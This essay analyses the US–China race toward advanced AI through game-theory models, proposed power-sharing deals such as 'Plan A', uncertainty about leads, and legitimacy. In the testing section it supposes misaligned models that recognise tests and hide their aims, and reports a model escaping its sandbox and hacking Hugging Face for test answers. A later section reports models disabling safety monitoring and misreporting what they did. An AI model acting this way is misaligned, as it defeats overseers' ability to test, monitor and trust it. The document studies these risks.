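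Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly public statements, polls and summits since 2023. These show that concern is widespread, but not that it is strong enough to change what leaders do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but their companies have kept building stronger systems.

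### Whether the danger is enough to stop a race

Much of this debate is about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as Root models it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that it is instead a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

*Against racing to AGI* moves from one game to the other in steps. The numbers are only illustrative, and their order is what matters.

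| Assumption added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race risks catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the risk of catastrophe doesn't end the prisoner's dilemma, because in the table it lowers only the payoff when both sides race. A state that holds back still does worse than one that races alone. But a misaligned AI could also ruin a state that races alone, so that payoff should probably be lower too, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion.

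Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, reached a less hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They consider two equally matched countries that each develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c from the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

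If finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20 and x is 0.25, accelerating alone gains a country 20. Both countries will accelerate if the added danger reduces their payoffs by less than that. If the reduction is larger, a country will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. But they can still get stuck in a race, because once one country accelerates, the other adds no further danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries jointly recognise the global risks and have ways to coordinate.

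Both sides of this argument think that enough shared fear would make restraint stable, and that each country would also need some assurance about the other. They disagree mainly about whether countries are frightened enough already. The RAND model fits a frontrunner rather poorly. If slowing down would reduce a frontrunner's chance of winning only from 0.9 to 0.8, it gains 8 from accelerating instead of 20, so a much smaller danger would be enough to hold it back.

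Fear of losing control may not be enough to stop a country from building superintelligence. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would build it. If a deal cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%, the same government would hold back.

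Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find a similar pattern among companies in their working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. According to UChicago Harris (2026), companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which this happens no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

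Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This result supports the idea that a frontrunner can gain time by giving up some of its freedom to race, provided its rivals believe the commitment.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a worked proposal for buying this sort of insurance. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it Plan A because it is what they recommend, rather than what they predict. In their scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo explained its four principles in an interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026):

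- **Buy time.** Governments forbid companies to set off an intelligence explosion by automating AI research.
- **Make research transparent.** Developers publish what happens in the data centres where they train advanced AI, including their training methods. Customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project has an overwhelming lead.
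- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, both sides lose the computing power they have added since signing it. Each could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the buildings without starting a world war.

In the mid-2030s, developers pause when AI surpasses top human experts. They then use large numbers of these systems to research alignment, and the pause can last until the problem is solved.

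This proposal is a form of power-sharing, since it would let China disable American data centres and catch up with American models. It would also gain a good deal of time and let outsiders observe each project closely. It would spread AI more widely than *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) but restrict progress less, since that treaty would halt all dangerous advances until people could make them safely.

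Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt such a plan. If racing carries a 50% risk and sharing carries 15%, the frontrunner in the worked example should accept any share above 0.53, or above 0.12 if a catastrophe counts as −1. The value of sharing as insurance depends on how much the same person thinks a deal would reduce the risk. Comparing Kokotajlo's 15% for sharing with the 15% that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest that sharing offers no protection.

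### How far to trust alignment tests

A frontrunner might hope to avoid paying for insurance by testing its AI first. If the system passes, it can race ahead safely.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that a new system is misaligned, and that aligned systems always pass an alignment test. If a misaligned system would pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to under 2%. But if a misaligned system can recognise the test and behave well, it might pass eight times in ten. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 12%, which is hardly better than not testing.

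Kokotajlo worries about this second case. A misaligned system that understands its situation could hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so developers might discover the failure only when it is too late to correct it.

An incident in 2026 showed a different weakness. During a test, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. A model that does this could get a high score without having the ability being tested.

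This is strong evidence that a test can go badly wrong, but one incident can't show how often that happens. It is also only indirect evidence of hidden misalignment, because people found out about it. Developers can learn from a failure like this, but Kokotajlo worries mainly about failures they can't detect.

Outside inspectors could notice that a company had skipped a test or ignored a bad result, and they could examine models it hasn't released. But if an AI system can fool its developers, it can probably fool inspectors from a rival who use the same tests. Sharing would then have to provide time to invent better tests, as well as more people to run the existing ones.

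### A leader who sees nothing to insure against

A leader who thinks alignment is easy will find the insurance argument unpersuasive. If racing carries a 2% risk and sharing carries 1%, the frontrunner should still insist on a share of about 0.89, compared with 0.90 if there were no risk. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development have already criticised Plan A, dismissing the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A leader must think the risk is substantial to want insurance, but needn't think destruction is inevitable.

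How substantial the risk must be depends on what the deal would do. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and the outcome is worth 0 if neither side builds superintelligence. If a catastrophe is worth −9, evenly matched sides can sustain a mutual ban once the risk exceeds 10%. The essay notes that a side with better odds may prefer a race if the risk is low enough. A frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning would prefer a race to a ban whenever the risk was below about 8%.

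This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, whose frontrunner is the first to pause. But their frontrunner can pause and probably still win later, whereas a permanent ban leaves nothing to win. A frontrunner might therefore refuse a permanent ban but accept a slower race that guarantees the loser a share.

Some leaders of AI companies have estimated a risk high enough to justify insurance on these numbers. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. But they may think the danger comes mainly from less careful developers, in which case winning the race themselves would look safer.

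### More developers and more accidents

Sharing can also create new dangers. If each developer has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, a single developer is much safer than a race with a 15% chance of one. But with five developers, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which is almost as high as in the race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competition makes this worse, because as more companies join a race, each spends more of its resources on speed and less on safety. They also find that when there are only a few competitors, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they can then work on both speed and safety. So a government that wanted to reduce the danger might prefer a few well-funded companies to many struggling ones.

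Widely shared AI can be dangerous even if it is aligned. *Against racing to AGI* points out that solving alignment wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse. Kokotajlo thinks societies could mostly manage misuse by small groups, but makes an exception for biological weapons, which may be easier to use than to defend against.

These are good reasons not to give everyone a copy of the best model, but much weaker reasons to refuse a rival a veto over dangerous training runs, because a veto doesn't add another developer. Plan A adds developers and relies on shared rules and openness to keep each of them careful. If those rules worked badly, spreading AI more widely could be more likely to cause a catastrophe than leaving it with one cautious frontrunner.

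### Using a lead to slow down

The main safety argument for refusing to share capabilities is that a cautious frontrunner might keep its lead and use the extra time to work on safety, as a strong team can in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that there was no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during the critical years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him. Amodei's two positions are compatible if the leading companies slow down by less than their lead over China.

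Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe how this could work between two companies. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of it. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high enough, the leader races to a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. At risk levels in between, either pattern can sustain itself.

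A lead allows only a limited pause. Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and the leader is two years' work ahead of what is safe. The leader would have to pause for four years to let safety research catch up. If the follower is one year's work behind and keeps racing, it draws level after one year, when the leader is still a year and a half's work ahead of what is safe. To pause for the remaining three years without falling behind, the leader needs its rival to pause as well.

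Fudenberg and Koh also find that a pause is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest models, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A frontrunner that keeps its work secret to protect its lead therefore makes the longer pause it may need harder to arrange.

In a close race, a rival that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack, but *The Manhattan Trap* points out that such a race leaves no spare time for safety. Equal rivals can have enough time only if they agree to take it. Plan A would deliberately make rivals equal. If the agreement collapsed, destroying the new data centres would slow them all down, but it wouldn't restore the frontrunner's lead, because its rivals would already have read its research.

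## Uncertainty about the lead itself

A frontrunner that trusts its AI completely may still doubt its lead. It might be behind without knowing it, its rivals might catch up, or the lead might not let it overrule anyone. Any of these would lower its chance of winning, and therefore the share of power it should insist on.

Suppose a frontrunner is 90% sure that it is ahead. If it is ahead, it sees an 85% chance that the lead will last long enough to matter, and if the lead lasts, a 90% chance that it will be decisive. The chance that all three conditions hold is then about 70%. If they do, the frontrunner would have a 95% chance of winning; otherwise, its chance would be 40%.

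1. A real lead contributes 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 to its chance of winning.
2. The possibility that the lead is not real contributes 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12.
3. The overall chance of winning is therefore 0.785.

Before accounting for costs, the frontrunner should accept a share as small as about 0.79, whereas it would demand 0.95 if it were sure of its lead.

Whether this makes a deal possible depends on the laggard's estimate of the frontrunner's chance of winning. Suppose the laggard also puts it at 0.785, and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting. The laggard will concede a share of up to 0.835. A frontrunner that is certain its lead is real needs at least 0.90, so the deal fails, but one that admits its doubts needs only 0.735, which leaves room for a deal.

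If both sides had started at 0.95 and both came to doubt it, the bargaining range would move down from 0.90–1.00 to 0.735–0.835 without widening. The laggard would get more, but agreement would be no easier. In this calculation, doubt makes agreement easier only when it corrects a frontrunner that was more confident than its rival.

### Whether the frontrunner is ahead

A country can be ahead in one aspect of AI and behind in another. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of when early leads last, separates the quality of a country's AI from how widely its economy uses AI and how much hardware it has to run AI on. For example, the United States could have the best models while China used weaker ones more widely.

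The United States and China may be pursuing different goals in AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. An American lead towards AGI is therefore weak evidence of a lead in AI generally.

The order of the leading companies can change quickly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would catch up in about a year if it started with a third of its rival's revenue. Revenue is only a rough guide to who has the best model, but it pays for the computing power to train the next one. If one American company overtakes another, the overtaken company loses the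 lead it was counting on, even though the United States stays ahead.

Outsiders have trouble measuring even one company's progress. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People are also poorly calibrated in surveys of this kind.

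METR has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But even an accurate estimate of the speedup at one company can't show how far ahead that company is. If AI is speeding up research at rival companies just as much, Anthropic's lead hasn't grown.

States have misjudged such races before. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Progress towards AGI may be even harder to judge. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor observable. If so, a country could reach AGI, or fall behind a rival that had, without being sure.

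### Whether the lead will last

Technological leads usually shrink, because rivals copy, invest and hire. A lead in AI might grow instead, if better AI speeds up AI research or if the income from using AI pays for more hardware. Sytsma calls a lead that widens in this way a *decisive economic advantage*. He simulates 4,000 contests between a leader and a follower to see when this advantage appears.

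The leader has a temporary head start of three to 24 months. The table shows the position after 20 years when investment responds quickly to differences in productivity.

| Head start | Gap tends to close | Gap tends to widen, but below 100-fold | Leader's income at least 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
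| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes the outcome more extreme but hardly changes how often the gap closes. In runs where the gap widens but stays below 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, far short of what it would need to dictate terms.

In 96% of the runs that reach a 100-fold gap, a lead in AI quality is self-reinforcing, because better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower. But a frontrunner shouldn't treat these percentages as its odds, because they depend on the wide ranges from which Sytsma drew each setting at random. For the setting that determines whether a lead is self-reinforcing, about five eighths of the range makes it so. The simulation also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that the AI works as intended.

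The size of a frontrunner's lead in months may matter less than whether being ahead helps it get further ahead. Even if AI speeds up the frontrunner's research, its lead may not grow, because copying may help the follower just as much.

Sytsma also tests what the follower can do once the leader is five times as rich. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and hardware supply prevent a 100-fold gap in about 93% of runs where AI progress doesn't feed on itself, but only about 12% of runs where it does. The follower may therefore lose its power to interfere, and with it much of its bargaining power, well before the lead is complete.

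### Whether the lead would be decisive

A country 100 times richer than its rival can still be unable to coerce it. Sytsma says that calling an economic advantage decisive does not imply an ability to coerce. CNAS makes a similar point about AGI, which a state would still have to turn into wealth, weapons or influence. The AI would need to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes that might be unworkable.

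Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest report that some writers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, think sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence. Others doubt it. The frontrunner would need to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear. Patell and Guest cite Coates, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for the view that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Coates concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely.

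Suppose a rival can fire 300 warheads, and each has an independent one in 100 chance of getting through. On average, three would land. To be 95% sure of stopping them all, the frontrunner would have to cut each warhead's chance of getting through to about one in 6,000. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent. A cyberattack on the rival's command system could stop every launch, while one hidden flaw in the frontrunner's defences could let dozens of warheads through.

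That leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Delaney's estimate was above 50%, and a reader's was below 10%. This doubt is also the hardest to remove. A frontrunner could learn from better intelligence who is ahead, and it will learn over time whether its lead lasts. But the only way to fully test whether a country could survive a nuclear-armed rival's retaliation is to provoke it, so even a frontrunner that is sure of its lead in every other way should still be unsure of this.

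### Deals made before anyone knows the winner

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that the United States and China may both prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble while neither knows which of them would win. Such a deal is like two people insuring each other's houses against lightning, which they can do only before lightning strikes one of the houses.

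In the essay's example, each country now controls 10 units of resources. The winner of a race would control 10,000 and the loser would be left with 1. Each country values resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. A race at even odds is therefore worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, or 1% of the total. Each would accept any guaranteed share above 1% instead of racing, which leaves 98% to divide however they like.

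The table applies the same formula to other odds, including the 0.785 from the earlier example.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Left to divide after both sides' minimums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 98% |
| 0.785 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 9% |

With these values, a frontrunner accepts an equal split if its chance of winning is below about 0.92. It would accept if it put that chance at 0.785, but would refuse if it were sure its lead was real and so put the chance at 0.95.

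Forethought shows that waiting for more information shrinks the gains from a deal on average. A rational frontrunner can't expect its estimate of its odds to rise on average, because if it did, it would already have raised it. Suppose the two sides will soon learn whether the frontrunner's lead is real, with a 70% chance that its odds rise to 0.95, leaving 37% to divide, and a 30% chance that they fall to 0.40, leaving 97%. The average left to divide would be 55%, compared with 86% today.

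This argument depends heavily on both sides disliking risk. If they valued shares in proportion to their size and each would lose 0.05 by fighting, agreeing would save them 0.10 in total, whether the frontrunner's chance of winning was 0.50 or 0.95. Learning who would win would change the terms of the deal but not the total saved. A deal is valuable as insurance only to a frontrunner that values half the future at much more than half the value of the whole.

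There is also a serious case for waiting, because people who sign early may not understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became very rich. A government that signed away part of the future before the value of AI was clear might regret it just as much, and couldn't easily undo the agreement.

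Forethought suggests protections such as capping how much anyone can commit, cancelling deals that were clearly foolish when they were made, and giving deals an end date. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. However, an end date brings back much of the original problem, because if one side is much stronger by then, it will demand new terms, and both sides may race to be the stronger one.

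Readers of Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a shorter version of the essay, proposed other kinds of deal. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser people to work out the terms later. This avoids the worst early mistakes, but a frontrunner would have to trust whoever interpreted the principles. Another reader wanted the two countries to build a single AI system together and each have some influence over it. A third thought that countries able to cooperate that well should agree not to build superintelligence until they knew how to make it safe.

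### The side that becomes confident first

A frontrunner would like to keep a generous offer open while it finds out whether its lead is real. Suppose the laggard offers it a share of 0.80, and ignore the costs of fighting. If the frontrunner has to decide now, it should accept, because racing is worth only 0.785. If it can investigate first, it will race when its lead proves real and accept when it doesn't, so its expected share rises to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905. But then the frontrunner accepts only when the laggard would have done better without the offer, so the laggard should set a deadline.

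The deal can also disappear if the frontrunner privately investigates whether its lead is real. Suppose each side would again lose 0.05 by fighting, and the laggard knows that the frontrunner has found the answer but doesn't know what it is.

- A frontrunner with a real lead needs at least 0.90. The laggard, which still puts the frontrunner's chance at 0.785, will concede only 0.835.
- If the frontrunner is willing to take 0.80, the laggard can infer that the lead isn't real. It should then concede no more than 0.45.

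An early deal to share power works best when neither side has private information about who is ahead. Otherwise, a side may seek a deal only after learning that it is behind, which is the problem health insurers face when people apply only after a bad diagnosis. This condition seems hard to meet when both governments have intelligence agencies and both sides' AI companies have secret models.

Forethought notes that the frontrunner has some reason to hold out, since waiting improves its bargaining position relative to the laggard's. The laggard can overcome this by offering the frontrunner a larger share now, which can still leave both better off than if they had waited. But this requires the laggard to recognise how weak it is and the frontrunner to admit that it might lose.

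Forethought accepts that signing early doesn't solve the commitment problem either. Its main suggestion is that both sides grow in proportion, so that neither can ever win by a single act of cheating. They might even limit their defences so that each could still hurt the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Forethought also imagines the two sides jointly building a military force, controlled by AI systems, to enforce the terms.

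Forethought is unsure whether any of these ideas would work but is more hopeful than not. Proportional growth seems the most plausible, because each side could respond to small violations before they became large. But the technology needed to break away may be easy to accumulate in secret, and a frontrunner that agreed to proportional growth would be giving up the chance of a decisive lead rather than sharing the gains from one.

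### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that rivals behave more sensibly when they know exactly how strong everyone is in some kinds of race, but not in others.

Their model extends Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, in which each side can improve its performance by cutting safety. In the new version, the better performer doesn't always win. How often it does depends on the *decisiveness* of the race, which is separate from whether the winner could then overrule everyone. With a performance lead of 0.5, a state wins about 73% of the time when decisiveness is 2 and more than 99% at 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is more likely to change the result.

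Emery-Xu and colleagues then vary what the states know. If each knows only its own capability, a weak state cuts safety to compensate, even against a rival it has no hope of beating. If both capabilities are public, states with very different capabilities can be more careful, but closely matched states cut safety drastically. In one worked case, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

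A race is never safer when each state knows only its own capability than when no state knows any capability, including its own. A state that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of being the stronger one, so it can't tell whether cutting safety would help it win or just endanger a victory it would have had anyway.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If the Soviets had revealed how few missiles they had, the race might not have happened.

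Their example of publicity making things worse is the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States hadn't treated its own satellite as urgent, but it launched one within four months of seeing how far the Soviets had got. Sputnik and the missile boasts are weak evidence for the model because they involve the same rivals in the same months, and the rocket that carried Sputnik was a modified missile, so American officials weren't reacting to the two separately.

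The model also leaves out bargaining. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the prize may be so large, and shift power so abruptly, that it makes little sense to treat the contest as a division of shares. Their results therefore concern how dangerous a race would be, which affects a bargain indirectly. If two close rivals learn that they are close, their race becomes more dangerous, so both have more to gain from avoiding it.

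### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, do let the two sides make a deal, and find that the size of the gap can decide whether it holds. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.)

In the model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries until one of them, unpredictably, reaches a transformative system. New technologies sometimes cause accidents that hurt both states. The leader can offer to share older discoveries if the laggard stops its own research. The leader then hands over one old discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

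With one set of values, the deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind:

- At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.
- At a gap of two, both sides prefer the deal.
- At a gap of three or more, the leader would rather race, because the laggard no longer frightens it.

Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*. It occurs when ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing without a deal. When ordinary AI is worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind either stays out of the race even without a deal or accepts a deal whenever the gap is large.

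A deal can be easier to reach when losing the race would be worse, because even a leader that is well ahead will give up something to remove a small chance of a terrible loss. In the same example, if losing is less bad, the leader won't share power at any gap.

The model also gives a reason to share technology rather than money. A laggard that takes money and stops research falls further behind, so the leader can eventually stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse from the start. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to start racing again. The deal can sometimes survive even if one side can't observe the other's research. For example, the leader could share something on a fixed schedule, so that the laggard doesn't need to know about each new discovery.

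The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building one within a decade, wanted something in return. The final treaty of 1968 guaranteed them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Such countries were close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to have reason to make this concession, but still far enough from one to accept it. It is less clear how much the guarantee achieved, since some research finds that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

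A frontrunner would find this deal easier to accept than most, because nothing in the model makes the leader share its transformative system once it has one. The laggard gets useful technology and keeps its ability to race, but if it expected the winner to have a decisive strategic advantage, it would also need a promise about what came afterwards.

### When to reveal a lead

Evidence that the lead is real can make a deal possible when disagreement is blocking one. The frontrunner that secretly learned its lead was real needed a 0.90 share of the prize, but the laggard would concede only 0.835. If the frontrunner can prove its strength, the laggard should concede anything up to the whole prize, so the two can reach a deal, though on very harsh terms for the laggard.

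A large, visible gap can also make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a laggard with low capability won't use one unless it catches up with the leader. A frontrunner that hides its strength from such a laggard may therefore encourage it to take dangerous shortcuts, even though it has no chance of catching up.

Revealing a narrow lead is more dangerous. If small differences in performance will decide the race, both sides have a strong reason to cut back on safety as soon as they learn how close they are. A laggard that discovers it is only one step behind may also stop wanting Stafford and Trager's deal. The two sides would do better to have an agreement ready before they compare their models, or to compare only what they need to verify it.

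Two rivals that both dislike risk should agree to share power before they compare results, because learning which one is ahead could remove their reason to insure each other. They would need strong enforcement in place before the comparison, since one of them would then learn that it had agreed to take less than it could have won.

The frontrunner can't tell which of these situations it is in by looking only at its own models. It needs to see what the laggard has, and the laggard will probably demand the same access in return.

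## Legitimacy and dependence on other people's consent

A frontrunner that has seen its rival's models and is certain of winning would still have to govern people who never consented to its rule, and some of them could make governing difficult.

A power is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe it is entitled to rule, and in the normative sense only if it really is. A dictator may use propaganda to convince nearly everyone that he has a right to govern when he has none, while a fairly elected government may have that right even though half the country doesn't believe it. Obedience doesn't prove either kind of legitimacy, since people may obey because a drone is watching them without believing that its owner has any right to give orders.

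### The selfish case for being accepted

A frontrunner that cares only about itself may still want people to believe in its right to rule. The argument goes like this:

1. Ruling people who don't accept the ruler is costly, because they hide things, work badly, go on strike and sometimes fight.
2. People are more likely to accept a ruler that gives them a share of power.
3. The ruler saves more through their acceptance than it gives up.
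4. The ruler therefore gains by sharing power.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which is easy to leave out. Suppose a frontrunner holds everything but loses 30% of it to guards, repairs and lost output because nobody accepts its rule. If people accepted its rule, it would lose only 5%, so it could give away up to 25% of the total and be no worse off. But if AI cut these losses to 3% without acceptance and 1% with it, acceptance would be worth only 2% of the total.

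Sharing power to win acceptance abroad can also reduce acceptance at home. American export law covers the sale of advanced chips but not renting them remotely, and Anthropic notes that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to cover remote rental too. The Senate hadn't passed the bill by May. A president who gave China more computing power to earn goodwill there would probably lose support in Congress.

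### American restraint after 1945

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry made a well-known version of this argument in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements that followed great wars. The winner of such a war can dominate other states, withdraw, or build an order that they are willing to join. Ikenberry calls it *strategic restraint* when the leading state accepts limits on its own power so that others will join willingly.

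In Ikenberry's account, the United States persuaded Western Europe and Japan to accept its leadership after 1945 by joining institutions such as NATO, whose rules made American policy more predictable and gave weaker states regular chances to argue with it. The United States used fewer resources to get its way, and it could hope that the rules would still serve its interests after its power declined.

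A leading state's willingness to share power can depend heavily on whether it expects its advantage to decline. Suppose there is one unit to divide each year, and imposing terms by force wastes a fifth of it. If the leader could impose a 0.9 share for itself for ten years but only 0.3 for the next 30, it would get 14.4 in total and the others would get 17.6. An equal split for all 40 years would give each side 20, so both would be better off agreeing to it. But if the leader expected to impose 0.9 throughout, it would get 28.8 by force and would refuse the equal split.

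A frontrunner with a decisive strategic advantage will, by definition, keep getting its way. Ikenberry's reasoning therefore applies much better to a frontrunner that expects others to catch up than to one that doesn't.

Realists, who think that power explains most of what states do, reply that American power held the order together. John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. The United States did ignore its partners on important matters. In 1956 it used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw from Suez, and in 1971 it stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting its allies. The nearby Soviet army also gave the allies a good reason to accept American leadership even when they disliked it.

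NATO outlived the Soviet Union, which seems to favour Ikenberry, but realists can also explain this because the United States was more dominant than ever in the 1990s. American dominance is a strong explanation of why the order survived serious quarrels, but a weaker one of why the United States consulted allies it could often have overruled.

Whoever is right, the order did not include the main rival, the Soviet Union. The United States shared some power with its allies, and offered the Soviets the Baruch Plan. This history gives an American frontrunner some reason to let Japan or the Netherlands have a say over AI, but much less reason to let China have one.

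### What a frontrunner needs other people for

Rulers have usually needed many people to carry out their orders. Wolfgang Kapp's supporters had troops when they seized Berlin in March 1920, but workers held a general strike, many civil servants wouldn't cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days.

AI could make leaders less dependent on other people's consent. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers for surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may end this need. It is writing about the Chinese Communist Party, but its argument isn't specific to China. In their research on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the same reasoning to the leaders of any country or AI project, who might build an AI workforce loyal only to them. They also warn that a small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for strategy,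 hacking and weapons design.

A frontrunner still needs other people while it is building its lead. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within a week. This is good evidence that employees can decide who runs an AI company, though these employees used their leverage to support a powerful leader, and many had money at stake.

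A frontrunner also depends on suppliers and allies. Anthropic credits the American lead in computing power to export controls and to companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026. China's access to foreign chips therefore matters a great deal, and the United States can't control that access alone. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

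AI probably won't replace all these people at once. Engineers work mostly on computers, so AI may replace them quite early, along with many officials. Replacing soldiers, electricians and the technicians who run chip factories also requires machines that can do physical work. The Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic, but people still have to build and repair the vehicles.

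A leader who replaces people with AI also needs the AI to obey. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that in October two of OpenAI's models wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, and then gave answers that didn't match what they had done. Nobody has explained this yet, so it isn't evidence of disloyalty. But a ruler who replaced unreliable people with such systems would still have unreliable subordinates, and would understand their failures less well.

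### When withholding consent works best

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its engineers could set it back 12 months by walking out today. A walkout would put the company behind its rival, so it has to take the engineers' demands seriously. If AI later does most of their work, a walkout might delay the company by only one month, leaving it five months ahead. The engineers' threat would also be weak today if the rival were three years behind.

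People whose cooperation the frontrunner needs have the most leverage while the race is close and AI can't yet do their jobs. Their leverage is weakest once the lead is decisive, when they would most want some control over how the frontrunner uses that lead.

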